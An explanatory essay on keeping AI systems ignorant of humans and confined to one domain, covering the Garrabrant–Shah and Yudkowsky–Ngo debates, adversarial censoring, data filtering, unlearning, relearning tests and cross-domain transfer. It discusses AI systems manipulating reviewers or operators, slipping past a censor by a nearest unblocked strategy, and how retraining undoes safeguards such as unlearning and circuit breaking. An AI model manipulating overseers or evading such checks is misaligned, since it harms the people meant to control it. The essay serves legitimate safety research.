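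Garrabrant later replied that builders need a boundary that keeps the dangerous reasoning out and leaves enough useful reasoning inside, without having to separate all good behaviour from all bad behaviour. An AI that thinks about how to make better transistors, and never about humans, might fit inside the boundary. People could also provide many of the bits themselves by turning what they want into a precise task before the AI begins. This works well for proving a theorem, because the theorem's statement settles what counts as success, but less well for the transit system. The team could specify travel times and a budget, but might forget to mention that passengers dislike standing in the rain, just as the broom's score left out the workshop floor.

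Another objection is that ordinary concepts already contain assumptions about people. Kumar and Garrabrant admit that even an abstract puzzle reveals something about whoever designed it. A commenter went further and argued that practically every useful way of dividing the world is implicitly human, with quantum field theory as a possible exception. For example, a measure of side effects has to treat some states of the world as equivalent, and its designers usually choose which ones based on what people care about.

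A defender of the proposal answered that the aim is to avoid particular hazards, such as manipulation, not to exclude everything related to humans. A definition of "human-independent" that allows only fundamental physics is therefore the wrong one. This answers the demand for total exclusion, since an AI can know that people prefer short journeys without knowing how to deceive a reviewer. The commenter still worried that pressure to reduce human modelling would make whatever modelling remained implicit and hard to detect. That would be a serious problem for a safeguard that depends on noticing when an AI starts thinking about people.

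### What Garrabrant and Shah still disagreed about

By February 2021, when Garrabrant discussed the subject with Shah in a recorded conversation, his main reason for avoiding human models had changed to making an AI easier to oversee. He thought 20 years of work might produce tools to distinguish an AI thinking about physics from one thinking about humans, but he saw no hope of distinguishing an AI that models people for legitimate reasons from one that does so to manipulate them. It would therefore be easier to ban modeling people altogether than to police why an AI does it.

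Shah agreed that manipulation is harder to detect in a system that models people, but he was much more optimistic about oversight. He also thought an AI's task mostly determines how much it learns about humans. An AI that designs transistors would mainly learn about transistors, even if people trained it, while one that works in sales would have to learn about customers.

Shah did change his mind on one point. If people judge only an AI's results, their feedback may reveal little about them. If they also judge how it reached those results, the AI will learn much more about how they think. Shah guessed that judging the process might multiply the information about humans in a physics system by ten, a number he said he had made up, but would make almost no difference in sales or marketing.

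Without such feedback, an AI would have to find its own way of reasoning, perhaps through a long search resembling evolution, and the result might be alien and hard to understand. Garrabrant considered this a different kind of risk from an AI whose human models make it hard to oversee. He wasn't sure which was worse and wanted research on both. Shah would not have put resources into avoiding human models, because he thought methods using human oversight were more than a hundred times as likely to work.

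Both men thought that an AI for science and engineering without models of humans was unlikely to succeed. Shah thought this approach might be the safer choice for a system somewhat more capable than people, because the system would not know enough about people to trick them. He was much more afraid of a vastly more capable version, which might seek resources, learn about the outside world to get them, and quickly learn about humans too. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on this approach forever. They also agreed that it would be better to steer AI towards physics and engineering than towards sales and marketing.

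### Models that learn from human text

Kumar and Garrabrant suggested in 2019 that an AI trained in computer-generated virtual worlds would be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on text and video made by people. The developers of today's general models mostly chose human text. To predict text that contains a mistake, a model has to anticipate the mistake, so this training rewards knowledge of how people go wrong. *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2025) describes large language models as "arguably the most predictive models of human cognition" available.

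Developers then commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. Filan (2024), in *33*, an interview with the researcher Scott Emmons, calls it one of the main ways of aligning language models and notes that people have long seen difficulties with it when models are smarter than their raters. The method makes human approval part of training, which is what the transit example warns about. In the 2021 conversation, Shah said that developers would have adopted human feedback even if nobody had worried about AI safety, because it is much easier than writing down a reward. Garrabrant conceded that Shah was probably right.

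The proposal therefore can't protect people from an ordinary language model unless developers remove the model's knowledge of them. Developers could instead train a separate system on other material, which is possible for some tasks. Shah gave the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and Garrabrant pointed out that a program can learn to play Go without modelling humans.

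The argument about audits still applies to a model that knows people well, because a check's independence also depends on who or what carries it out. A program that checks a mathematical proof step by step has no psychology for the model to exploit. The team working on the transit system could measure journey times in a simulation the AI had never seen. People would still have to decide whether journey times were the right thing to measure, and the AI might know how to influence that decision.

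## Can a model be trained to know little outside its domain?

Most capable models learn from text on nearly every subject, so a developer who wants one that knows little outside its domain has to intervene in its training. Drexler's knowledge metering would control what the model is taught. *Censoring out-of-domain representations*, a short post about an idea from a MIRI research workshop, instead describes letting the model learn from whatever its task provides, with training that also erases information about anything outside the domain.

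### A second network as censor

The post concerns an AI that can reason about most subjects but has a task in only one. The best solution it finds may lie outside that subject. For example, it might alter its own sensors instead of the object they measure, or influence people's feelings instead of solving the problem they gave it. Forbidding all such actions would require an exact definition of the domain, so the post proposes limiting what the AI's internal representations contain, which are the numbers a neural network computes between its input and output.

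Edwards and Storkey (2015) had described the underlying method in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*. They intended it for decisions that must not favour a particular group and data that must not identify anyone. A second network, called the adversary, learns to predict a sensitive fact from the first network's representations. Training then changes the first network to make those predictions less accurate. In the workshop's version, the adversary would predict facts outside the AI's domain, such as how a conversation between two people will continue.

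An AI that knew nothing at all about the outside world might do its job badly. The post would therefore erase only the information that goes beyond a simple model of the outside world that the developers already consider safe. One way to write the first network's objective is

L_task + λ × max(0, L₀ − L_A)

The network is trained to minimize this sum. L_task measures how badly the network does its job. L_A is the adversary's error in predicting out-of-domain facts from the network's representations, and L₀ is the safe model's error on the same facts. There is no penalty unless L_A is lower than L₀, in which case the penalty grows with the difference, L₀ − L_A. λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to L_task. The adversary's own training pushes L_A down.

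Suppose the safe model's error is 2.0, the adversary's is 1.4 and λ is 5. The penalty is then 5 × (2.0 − 1.4) = 3, so erasing the extra information lowers the network's total loss as long as its task loss rises by less than 3. In one of the post's examples, an AI does engineering inside a closed box, and the developers count its own hardware as outside the box, so the adversary's questions can include that hardware.

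A commenter objected that the adversary needs a very specific definition of what counts as outside the domain. Without one, training would find the best solution that adversary doesn't detect, which is a nearest unblocked strategy. Another commenter saw no good way to censor all out-of-domain knowledge. One respondent also conceded that the method wouldn't hold for extremely capable systems, because it makes learning about the outside world less rewarding but doesn't rule it out. An AI in the engineering box would still have a strong incentive to learn obvious facts about what is just beyond the walls.

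The commenters then discussed a whitelisting variant, in which developers would start with a scheme that censors everything the AI knows, for instance by penalising any ability to predict its own input. They would then train the censor to carry no information about the permitted domain, so that it can't erase anything relevant to that domain. They would need examples from the permitted domain only, but those examples may imply a wider or narrower domain than they intended, and they might not find out in advance. The commenters suggested a test using a translation system of the kind Google described in November 2016, which learns to translate between languages A and B and between B and C, and can then translate from A to C without having practised it. Researchers could try to censor only translation from A to C and see whether translation from C to A disappears too.

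Censoring has had discouraging results in other settings. According to *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, censored models either failed to learn their task or still leaked the sensitive information, and for some tasks it was impossible to stop a model from learning that information. *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* (2024) notes that adversarial training is often unstable because the two networks have opposite objectives. A simpler mathematical method avoids this conflict, but the removed labels can sometimes still be decoded. A high L_A may mean that the information is gone, or only that the adversary is too weak to find it.

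### Filtering the training data

Developers can try to keep a model ignorant of a subject by leaving it out of the training text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology that could be relevant to weapons. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their stricter filter removed documents containing at least two terms from a list, about 8 per cent of the main training set. In the last stage of training, a milder version ran a small classifier on the flagged documents and kept those classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

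Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model knows. The standard test in this area has four options per question, and O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent right. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and built a second test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored no better than chance on this second test, and their scores on unrelated subjects and everyday reasoning did not noticeably fall.

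In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove a model's knowledge of medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while keeping its knowledge of biology. They filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents, because an article about growing vegetables indoors may contain one clause about food poisoning. Models can learn from such small fragments. GPT-2, for example, learned some basic French from English pages that quoted a French sentence or two, even though its training set was meant to be English.

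Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Token filtering slightly reduced the score in biology, which is close to medicine, and had no effect on more distant subjects.

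Filtering had a greater effect on larger models, but Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a much larger model might learn the subject from the few passages the filter misses. O'Brien's models, the largest in either experiment, are small compared with those of the leading laboratories, so nobody can tell from these results how a frontier model would behave.

Both experiments also used a blacklist, removing one subject and keeping the rest, whereas a domain-restricted AI is supposed to know its own subject and little else. Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026) built something closer to that in *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*. Their model, Mini-Enedina, has 37.5 million parameters and learned only how to analyse loaded beams, from examples generated by physics simulations. All its outputs had the required structure, and its perplexity was 1.08, where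 1 would mean that it predicted every token with certainty. Such a model has had no chance to learn about its operators. But the simulations could already analyse beams, so the result doesn't show that a model trained so narrowly could invent anything.

Discarding text can also make a model worse. The experiments in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) suggest that, with enough computing power, training on unfiltered text works best, and that large models trained for long enough can tolerate even junk text. These experiments tested filters that select text for quality rather than subject. Still, a developer who keeps only chemistry text discards far more than the 8 per cent O'Brien's team removed, and there may not be enough additional chemistry text to replace it.

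Knowledge of people would be harder to filter out than any of these subjects. O'Brien and colleagues compared their results with other work in which filtering out toxic text had not reliably made models safer. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of the documents, but not for propensities such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests, which don't depend on precise knowledge. A model could learn something about how to flatter a manager from nearly every novel, email and newspaper, so a filter strict enough to remove that knowledge would leave little human text.

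### The relearning test

A model may score low on an exam because it lacks the knowledge or because it has learned to answer badly. Researchers use a relearning test to check which is more likely. They train the restricted model briefly on the excluded subject and measure how much text it needs to catch up with an unrestricted model. If it catches up almost at once, it probably still had most of the knowledge. If it needs about as much text as a model never trained on the subject, the knowledge was probably absent.

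Unlearning, which is further training intended to remove specific knowledge from a finished model, does especially poorly on this test. A common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal state towards a random direction on text about the unwanted subject and keeps it steady on other text. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) compared RMU with filtering in 254-million-parameter models trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the excluded subject. They also tested their own method, which stores biology in a reserved part of the network and then deletes that part. Rathi and Radford ran a similar comparison for medicine.

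| Experiment | Method | Text needed to catch up with an unrestricted model |
|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues, biology | Unlearning (RMU) | 13 million tokens |
| | Filtering out biology | 85 million tokens |
| | Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | 92 million tokens |
| | Reserving a part of the network and deleting it | 92 million tokens |
| Rathi and Radford, medicine, largest model | Document filtering | 1.5 times as much as after RMU |
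| | Token filtering, with the medical words still visible as context | 3 times as much as after RMU |
| | Token filtering, with the medical words hidden | 13 times as much as after RMU |

The unlearned biology model needed only about a seventh as much text to catch up as the strictly filtered one, so it must have retained a good deal of its biology knowledge. This would not have been apparent from its exam score. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, the unlearned model started worse at predicting medical text than the filtered ones but improved almost immediately.

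O'Brien and colleagues ran a longer test on their larger models. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens, whereas safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within several hundred steps. The team also retrained their models on ordinary encyclopedia text, as a company might do for innocent reasons. This quickly weakened a safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal state on unwanted subjects. It didn't weaken the filtering, because the filtered models had no hidden knowledge to recover.

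The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes careful selection of training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove from a model after release, but this is only a comparison with other safeguards. Three hundred million tokens is about 0.05 per cent of what O'Brien's models were trained on, and the team admits that anyone able to run a hundred training steps could run thousands more. They think good text on the subject would be harder to get. Rathi and Radford also found that larger models need less retraining, in proportion to their original training, to undo whichever safeguard they have, although the decline is steeper for unlearning.

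### Deleting what a model has learned

Yudkowsky's objection that a general system has no separate module for cars applies to any attempt to delete knowledge from a finished model. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) looked for such modules. They pruned a general language model with about a billion parameters, removing parts of the network and keeping those that seemed most important for predicting Python code. After some further training on Python, the smaller model recovered its skill. But removing parts at random worked about as well, so the network doesn't seem to have had separate parts for Python, or at least they could not find them with this method.

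Pruning still took less data to produce a small Python model than training a new one or using distillation, in which a new network learns to reproduce the outputs of an existing one. However, Michaud and colleagues didn't test what else their pruned language models could do, so they had no evidence that the model that was good at Python had lost its other abilities.

They did examine forgetting in much smaller networks that had learned two unrelated sets of puzzles. They pruned these networks as much as they could without losing skill at the first set, and often found that some skill at the second survived, though the result varied from network to network. When they trained the network with a penalty for using more parts before pruning it, they could prune it further and the second skill did not come back. So, at least in a toy network, skills that are entangled by default can still be separated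 with some effort.

Shilov and colleagues created a module instead of searching for one. In each layer of their Wikipedia model, they reserved a small part for biology, including 64 of 4,096 units in one component. During training, text labeled as biology could change only the reserved part. For some of the other text, they switched that part off so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. After training, they set the reserved part to zero.

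This method handles mislabelled text better than filtering does. Shilov and colleagues showed this by training a model on stories in English and Spanish and treating Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. Once the reserved part of the model had begun to specialise in Spanish, the unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed that part too. After the reserved part was deleted, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled text. A filter would have let all 144 million tokens through. The leak shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

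Reaching the same general ability took about 5 or 6 per cent more computing power, but one training run gives developers two models, one with knowledge of the subject and one without. The model's slightly weaker general ability may explain part of its good result in the relearning test, because after adjustment for this difference, its later progress matched that of the model with the looser filter.

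Distillation can make shallow forgetting more durable. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), researchers took a model with an unwanted ability and trained it to imitate the outputs of a model without it. The forgetting did not last, but it did when they trained a randomly initialised network on the same outputs. So a model can behave as if it were ignorant and still hold the knowledge, while a new network trained only on that behaviour does not acquire it. In practice, developers can make a model unlearn something and then distil it into a new one. The new models resisted relearning far better than the unlearned originals, though the gain was smaller for arithmetic unlearned with RMU. This gives some support to Drexler's expectation that distillation would leave unwanted knowledge behind. However, the method requires training a second model, and O'Brien and colleagues note that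 earlier work on distillation had not tested models larger than 500 million parameters.

### Keeping a general model on its subject

Businesses often want something more modest, such as a shop's chatbot that answers questions about the shop and declines to write poems or computer code. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) compared ways to do this, using general models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In one experiment, they allowed a model to do mathematics and run simple programs, trained it to refuse several other kinds of task, and then gave it requests unlike any of these.

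A written instruction to stay on the subject led the model to refuse only 28 per cent of the unfamiliar requests. Training on examples of good answers and refusals raised this to 52 per cent, and circuit breaking raised it to 96 per cent. A small separate classifier that read the model's internal state flagged 93 per cent. Circuit breaking also refused 16 per cent of the permitted requests, no more than the instruction alone did, while the classifier refused 4 per cent. When the permitted tasks were classification and writing, training on examples led the model to refuse only 28 per cent of unfamiliar requests, compared with 42 per cent for the instruction.

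None of these methods removes knowledge from the model. Yunis and colleagues found that training on examples altered the model's internal state only near the end of a request, and they suggest that this leaves weaknesses for an attacker to exploit. The classifier doesn't change the model at all, and neither does the detector in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026). The detector breaks the internal state of a 2-billion-parameter model into interpretable features and follows how they change from layer to layer. It learns the usual pattern from in-domain text and flags text that departs from it, so nobody has to define what is outside the domain, which was the main difficulty with the adversary.

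A safeguard that checks only the subject of a request or answer may be good enough for a shop, but it is a poor substitute for ignorance if the worry is the AI's own planning. A model that refuses to discuss its operators may still use what it knows about them while it designs a battery.

A model that knows little about a domain can still learn to refuse questions about it, however. Rathi and Radford found that their most strictly filtered model learned to refuse medical questions about twice as reliably as the unfiltered one, without refusing ordinary requests more often. It seems to have learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. For the same reason, it was bad at telling one branch of medicine from another, so its developers could not have allowed neurology while forbidding infectious disease.

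### Narrow skills that need broad training

A restriction can also damage the skill it is supposed to leave alone, as Michaud and colleagues showed with an artificial puzzle. The network sees a string of ones and zeros that includes four groups of four digits. Some digits in the string indicate which groups count, and the network has to report whether the total number of ones in those groups is odd or even. In the hard version all four groups count, so the answer depends on 16 digits at once.

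None of the 40 networks trained on the hard version alone had learned it after two billion examples. Another 40 were trained on a mixture of the hard version and the four easy versions in which only one group counts. Of these, 27 learned the hard version, usually within 200 million examples. This is probably because a network can first work out whether each group is odd or even and then combine the four results, which is a far smaller problem than starting with 16 digits.

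The result shows that a list of permitted subjects can leave out something a model needs for a task, even when the task gives no obvious sign of it. Someone who wanted a network to solve only the hard puzzle would have had no reason to include the easy ones, and would have concluded that no network of this size could solve it. Michaud and colleagues call the puzzle fairly contrived and point out that a self-driving car doesn't need to read the internet, so the result doesn't show that a model needs broad training to learn chemistry.

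### Reading what it never learned

A model that never learned a subject can still answer questions about it when given a relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues had Anthropic's language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 biology questions based on summaries of research papers. An expert was meant to be able to answer them from memory, and anyone to answer them with the right summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary. Shilov and colleagues expect the same of models from which they have deleted a subject. Circuit breaking did better on this test because it interferes with the processing of the subject wherever the information comes from, and O'Brien's team recommends combining it with filtering. But no combination they tried withstood retraining and a supplied text at once.

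Rathi and Radford add that a very capable model might learn a missing subject from a few examples returned by a search tool. However, they say a model that has to work out an unfamiliar subject step by step gives a monitor more to notice, provided it writes the steps down.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who could find the dangerous text for the model could also have read it without the model. They see a use for the weakness, since a company could connect a filtered model to a specialised database for trusted customers only. The first point is reassuring about people who misuse a model, but not about an AI that does the searching itself, such as a system that learned nothing about its operators in training but has access to their email. The builders would then have to control the system's documents, search tools and stored notes as strictly as its training data.

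## Does great skill in one domain bring skill in others?

The models that researchers have narrowed so far are small, and none is outstanding even in its own subject. The early proposals, however, concern a system that does its job far better than any person could. Yudkowsky argues that this much skill is hard to confine to one domain, because the training that produces it tends to produce skill in other domains too.

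### Red cars and blue cars

A system that had learned to drive red cars very well would also be able to drive blue ones without practice. Yudkowsky used this comparison in September 2021, in a written conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. He also uses it in a list of the dangers of AGI on MIRI's website, writing that "all red-car-driving algorithms generalize to the capability to drive blue cars".

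The argument has two premises. The first is that the same patterns solve both problems, because steering, braking and judging distance work the same way whatever the car's colour. The second is that optimisation finds those shared patterns before it finds a method that works only for red cars. Yudkowsky expects this of gradient descent, which trains a neural network through many small adjustments, and of other plausible search methods. He reasons that a hard problem contains many subproblems, and that a search will usually find a few coherent patterns that solve all of them before it finds a separate trick for each. The coherent patterns then also work on problems outside the training.

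Both premises are plainly true of cars but much less obvious for a distant pair of skills, such as designing a molecular tool and flattering a laboratory manager. Yudkowsky's evidence for distant pairs is the human brain, which he remarked has a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex". Natural selection rewarded people for chipping flint handaxes and outwitting each other, never for building nuclear power plants, yet the brains it produced later built those too.

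One reader of the conversation wondered whether anybody could have observed a species that was good only at mathematics. Evolution would never have selected a species for proving theorems, so any species that proves them must be reusing abilities it evolved for other purposes. Humans therefore show that one kind of mind can have both mathematical and other skills, but they are weaker evidence that every good mathematician must have both.

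Yudkowsky also cited a 2008 debate in which, as he recalled it, the economist Robin Hanson expected that AI would have to learn many specific domains separately, with little carrying over between them. The language model GPT-3 later handled many kinds of task after one kind of training. Yudkowsky thought it generalised more widely, with a simpler design, than even he had argued for in 2008. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 counted against Hanson's view.

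The red-car argument is about ability and leaves open whether a system would use it. Yudkowsky allows that somebody might build an AI that can drive blue cars but refuses to. He doesn't expect that training an AI only on red cars would leave it unable to drive blue ones. An AI trained on red cars might never consider driving a blue one, yet still be able to drive it well if it did. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that a true red-only driver is impossible, but he expects that building one would take deliberate work and that developers would find the general driver first.

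### A system that knows only mathematics

Ngo asked about a system trained on theorems, perhaps with an opponent that sets it problems. He thought it could become far better than any person at proving theorems without having goals about the world. It would understand mathematics, and perhaps some other sciences, more deeply than people do, but nothing else.

Ngo considered human evolution a poor guide to a system trained on theorems. People evolved in bodies that had to survive all day, often in competition with one another. Their genes pass on so little knowledge that each person has to learn about the world, which favours a general ability to learn and pursue goals. Training on theorems includes none of these conditions. Ngo expected that a system would also lack long-term memory, or any awareness of being an AI in training, if these brought it no reward. An AI trained on experiments that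 last a few days might lose track of its task when it had to work for a month.

Yudkowsky answered the last point by citing Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he remembered it, was trained on passages of about 380 tokens and could then handle passages of about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by a tenfold increase but said he would be a little surprised by a hundredfold one.

Yudkowsky replied that mathematicians constantly pursue goals, since they prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. He thought that people who don't know what two tasks have in common will overestimate how separate they are. Ngo said that ignorance can also cause the opposite error, because people who don't know how different abilities work will lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and gave the example of someone who had never heard of eyes and ears and so might assume that anything able to see can also hear.

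Yudkowsky imagined a "shallow mind" that proves the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, after memorising a huge number of fairly simple proof patterns through self-play. Wide memory and deep search would make up for its lack of abstract understanding. He wasn't sure this would work, but nothing in his view of intelligence ruled it out. He also found it plausible that a superhuman prover of formal theorems without wider aims would be much easier to build than other powerful systems. He thought an AI that only studies data from experiments it had no part in would be more dangerous than such a theorem prover, but perhaps less dangerous than one that designs experiments. He mainly doubted how much anyone could achieve with such limited systems.

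He even expected the first workable solution to the alignment problem, if there is one, to be 98 per cent a matter of the AI not thinking about dangerous topics that its task doesn't absolutely need. The other 2 per cent would be thinking about one dangerous topic without coming up with a lethal strategy in that area. On this view, an AI's safety would depend mostly on domain restriction. The red-car argument is a reason to think that builders have to engineer this restriction, because training a system on a single subject won't supply it.

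Ngo conceded that aligning arbitrarily capable AIs seems very difficult. He accepted that one has to reason about such systems mainly from the work they do, since little can be said about how they do it. His claim covered systems that can do research beyond human ability but are far from arbitrarily capable. He also granted that the helpful and manipulative parts of an AI's plan are not different in kind, and hoped only that training could make the helpful part much larger, perhaps 99 per cent to 1 per cent. Yudkowsky replied that an AI that designs molecular machines and spends 1 per cent of its time on how to kill its operators is lethal.

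### Extra training in one subject

Since 2025, researchers have measured transfer, where skill gained in one domain makes a system better at another or quicker to learn it. Most give a general language model extra training in one subject, then test it on others.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues compared more than 20 published models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had improved little in other domains. Because these models differed in many ways, the team also ran a controlled experiment, training copies of Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems only. One copy learned to imitate long worked solutions from a larger model. Another learned by reinforcement, writing its own solutions and receiving a reward when the final answer was right.

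| Average score (per cent) | Mathematics | Other reasoning (science, medicine, code, planning) | Other tasks (such as conversation and following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitating solutions | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

The model trained by reinforcement improved in all three groups, although it was trained only on mathematics. The imitator lost more than half its score on the tasks that require little reasoning. However, about two-thirds of the reinforcement model's gain on other reasoning tasks comes from a single planning test, on which its score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. The original model may have scored so low partly because it didn't present its answers properly. The same problem can lower a model's score after training. *Can One Domain Help Others?*, a 2025 study of training across several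 domains, found that a model trained on code sometimes answered other questions in a form that hid its correct answers.

Skill also seems to transfer less between domains that are less alike. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 published models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy had risen by 2.87 percentage points in the domains the models had trained on and fallen by 3.19 points in others. The team then trained three copies of a small model on 40,000 problems each, one on mathematics, one on code and one on subjects that depend more on background knowledge. Training on mathematics improved performance in code, and the reverse, but neither reliably improved performance in law, finance or medicine. Training on the knowledge-heavy subjects did improve performance in mathematics and code.

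Transfer between domains was just as uneven in other experiments. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model gained about 20 points on a mathematics test whichever of four subjects it practised, but it improved at logic and puzzles mainly when it practised those. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), training on ordinary chat requests improved mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics did. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that a model trained on games improved by 21.8 per cent in algebra, even though it stayed poor at the games.

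If a model gets better at mathematics no matter what it practises, it could probably already do much of the mathematics, and practice made it more reliable. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found signs of this when they compared the strategies in a Qwen model's solutions before and after it trained on 48,000 mathematics problems. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Only 12.7 per cent of the solutions after training used a strategy that was missing from 16 attempts at the same question before training.

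Cheng and colleagues explain transfer as a change in which strategies a model tends to use. Training strengthens the strategies that worked on the practice problems. The model then improves on other tasks that those strategies solve, and gets worse at tasks that need a strategy it now uses less. When the team trained a Gemma model on the same problems, its scores on many other tasks moved in the opposite direction from Qwen's. So whether the red-car premises hold for two subjects depends partly on what the particular model had learned before.

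### Models that learned nothing else

Extra training can't show whether learning mathematics creates other abilities in a model that already has some of them, so testing this requires an untrained network. In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) trained such networks with up to 14 billion parameters. They trained some only on mathematics, using about 3.2 million questions with worked answers, and others only on programming problems. The largest programming model solved 51 per cent of the problems in a competitive programming test, compared with 60 per cent for a model of the same size that had first been trained on general text.

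The networks trained on one subject, mathematics or code, did poorly at the other, as did the models that learned from general text before specialising. The two subjects are closely related, and each helped with the other in Hu's experiment, so this is good evidence that a network can learn a demanding skill without learning a related one.

This evidence only partly supports Ngo. The networks learned by imitating worked answers, the method that transferred worse in Huan's experiment, and they did not surpass the best people. In 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that failing on examples slightly outside its training is a sign that a system has only shallow knowledge. By that standard, these networks' knowledge may be shallow, whereas the red-car argument is about systems that have learned something deeper. Yudkowsky would need evidence that deeper skill brings wider skill, and Ngo would need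 a network that outdoes the best mathematicians but is helpless in other domains.

General training also helped these networks in their own subjects. Hassid and colleagues first trained some of them on less than a thousandth of the usual amount of general text. In most cases this closed between 25 and 84 per cent of the gap to the models with full general training. Because the text wasn't chosen to teach mathematics or programming, they suspect it helped by providing better starting values for the network and some basic language. *Nothing from Something* (2026) similarly found that models learned new mathematical concepts faster if they had learned language beforehand. Developers who want a system to be as good as possible at mathematics therefore have a reason to start with a broader one, even if a narrow one could eventually catch up.

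### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's general model, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) explains that he released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The proof is 17 million lines long, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (Golden, 2026, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*).

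This proof shows that a broadly trained system can do mathematics at the highest level, but not that a narrow system couldn't have found it. Nobody has seen a mathematics-only system fail at the problem with comparable computing power and expert help. Anthropic's mathematicians used a general model because they had one at hand. The other mathematical successes of 2026, such as the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI released in September, don't settle the question either unless somebody runs a narrow system on the same problems.

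The finished proof does not obviously require knowledge of people. It depends directly only on Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and a proof checker can test each attempt without human approval. A system could in principle learn from the library and the checker alone. Claude's broad knowledge may still have helped a great deal. The proof draws on published results, which a general model can read about but a narrow one would need in formal form. A system without human language could also hardly have worked with Alpöge in the same way.

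Explaining the proof to people is a separate task. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told Golden that the computer had accepted the proof but that he did not understand it yet. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is an unfinished 265-page guide, written with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. Yudkowsky's 2021 allowance was for an AI that proves theorems without having to explain them to humans. This allowance matters in practice because people can check and use a result like the Riemann proof before anyone has explained it.

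The proof also can't show what other skills come with mathematical skill. Claude can prove theorems, write, program and converse, but it trained on all of these, so its other abilities need not come from its mathematics.

### How near is near enough?

Two subjects that look different can still be close in the way that matters for the red-car argument. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, 2026) separates a problem's topic from the method used to solve it. The topics were probability and combinatorics, the mathematics of counting arrangements. One method is to find a quantity that stays the same while everything else changes, and the other is to count a single collection in two ways to get an equation. The team trained five models on one combination of topic and method at a time, then tested each model on problems that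 shared only the topic or only the method with its training.

Training on the same method raised scores by an average of 10.8 points more than training on the same topic. The difference was 14.3 points when the team repeated the experiment with number theory, geometry and two other methods. Yet problems that shared a topic were more similar in wording than problems that shared a method. One of the five models scored lower on average after training on the right topic with the wrong method.

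This complicates domain restriction, because a whitelist of permitted subjects sorts tasks by topic. Proving a theorem and getting a manager's approval are very different topics, but both can involve working backwards from a goal to the steps that lead there. If training strengthens that general method, the whitelist won't separate the skills it was meant to separate. However, Goudarzi's experiments cover only mathematics, so they don't show that a method for proofs carries over to dealing with people.

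The nearness of two domains is measurable. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) divides a model's score in one field after training in another by the score of a specialist in that field. The average across fields of mathematics was 0.92. But this ratio gives training credit for whatever the model could do already. Suppose a model scores 40 in topology before any extra training, 46 after training in algebra and 50 after training in topology. The ratio is 46/50 = 0.92, although algebra supplied only 6 of the 10 points that topology did. A fairer measure subtracts the starting score:

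transfer = (46 − 40) / (50 − 40) = 0.6

Even this measure misses an ability that is close but not yet present. Yudkowsky's worry includes a system that has never dealt with people and could learn to do so very quickly. The relearning test can be adapted to look for this. Researchers would train one network from scratch on mathematics alone, then teach it a second subject and compare it with a blank network learning the same thing:

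saving = 1 − (text the mathematician needs / text the blank network needs)

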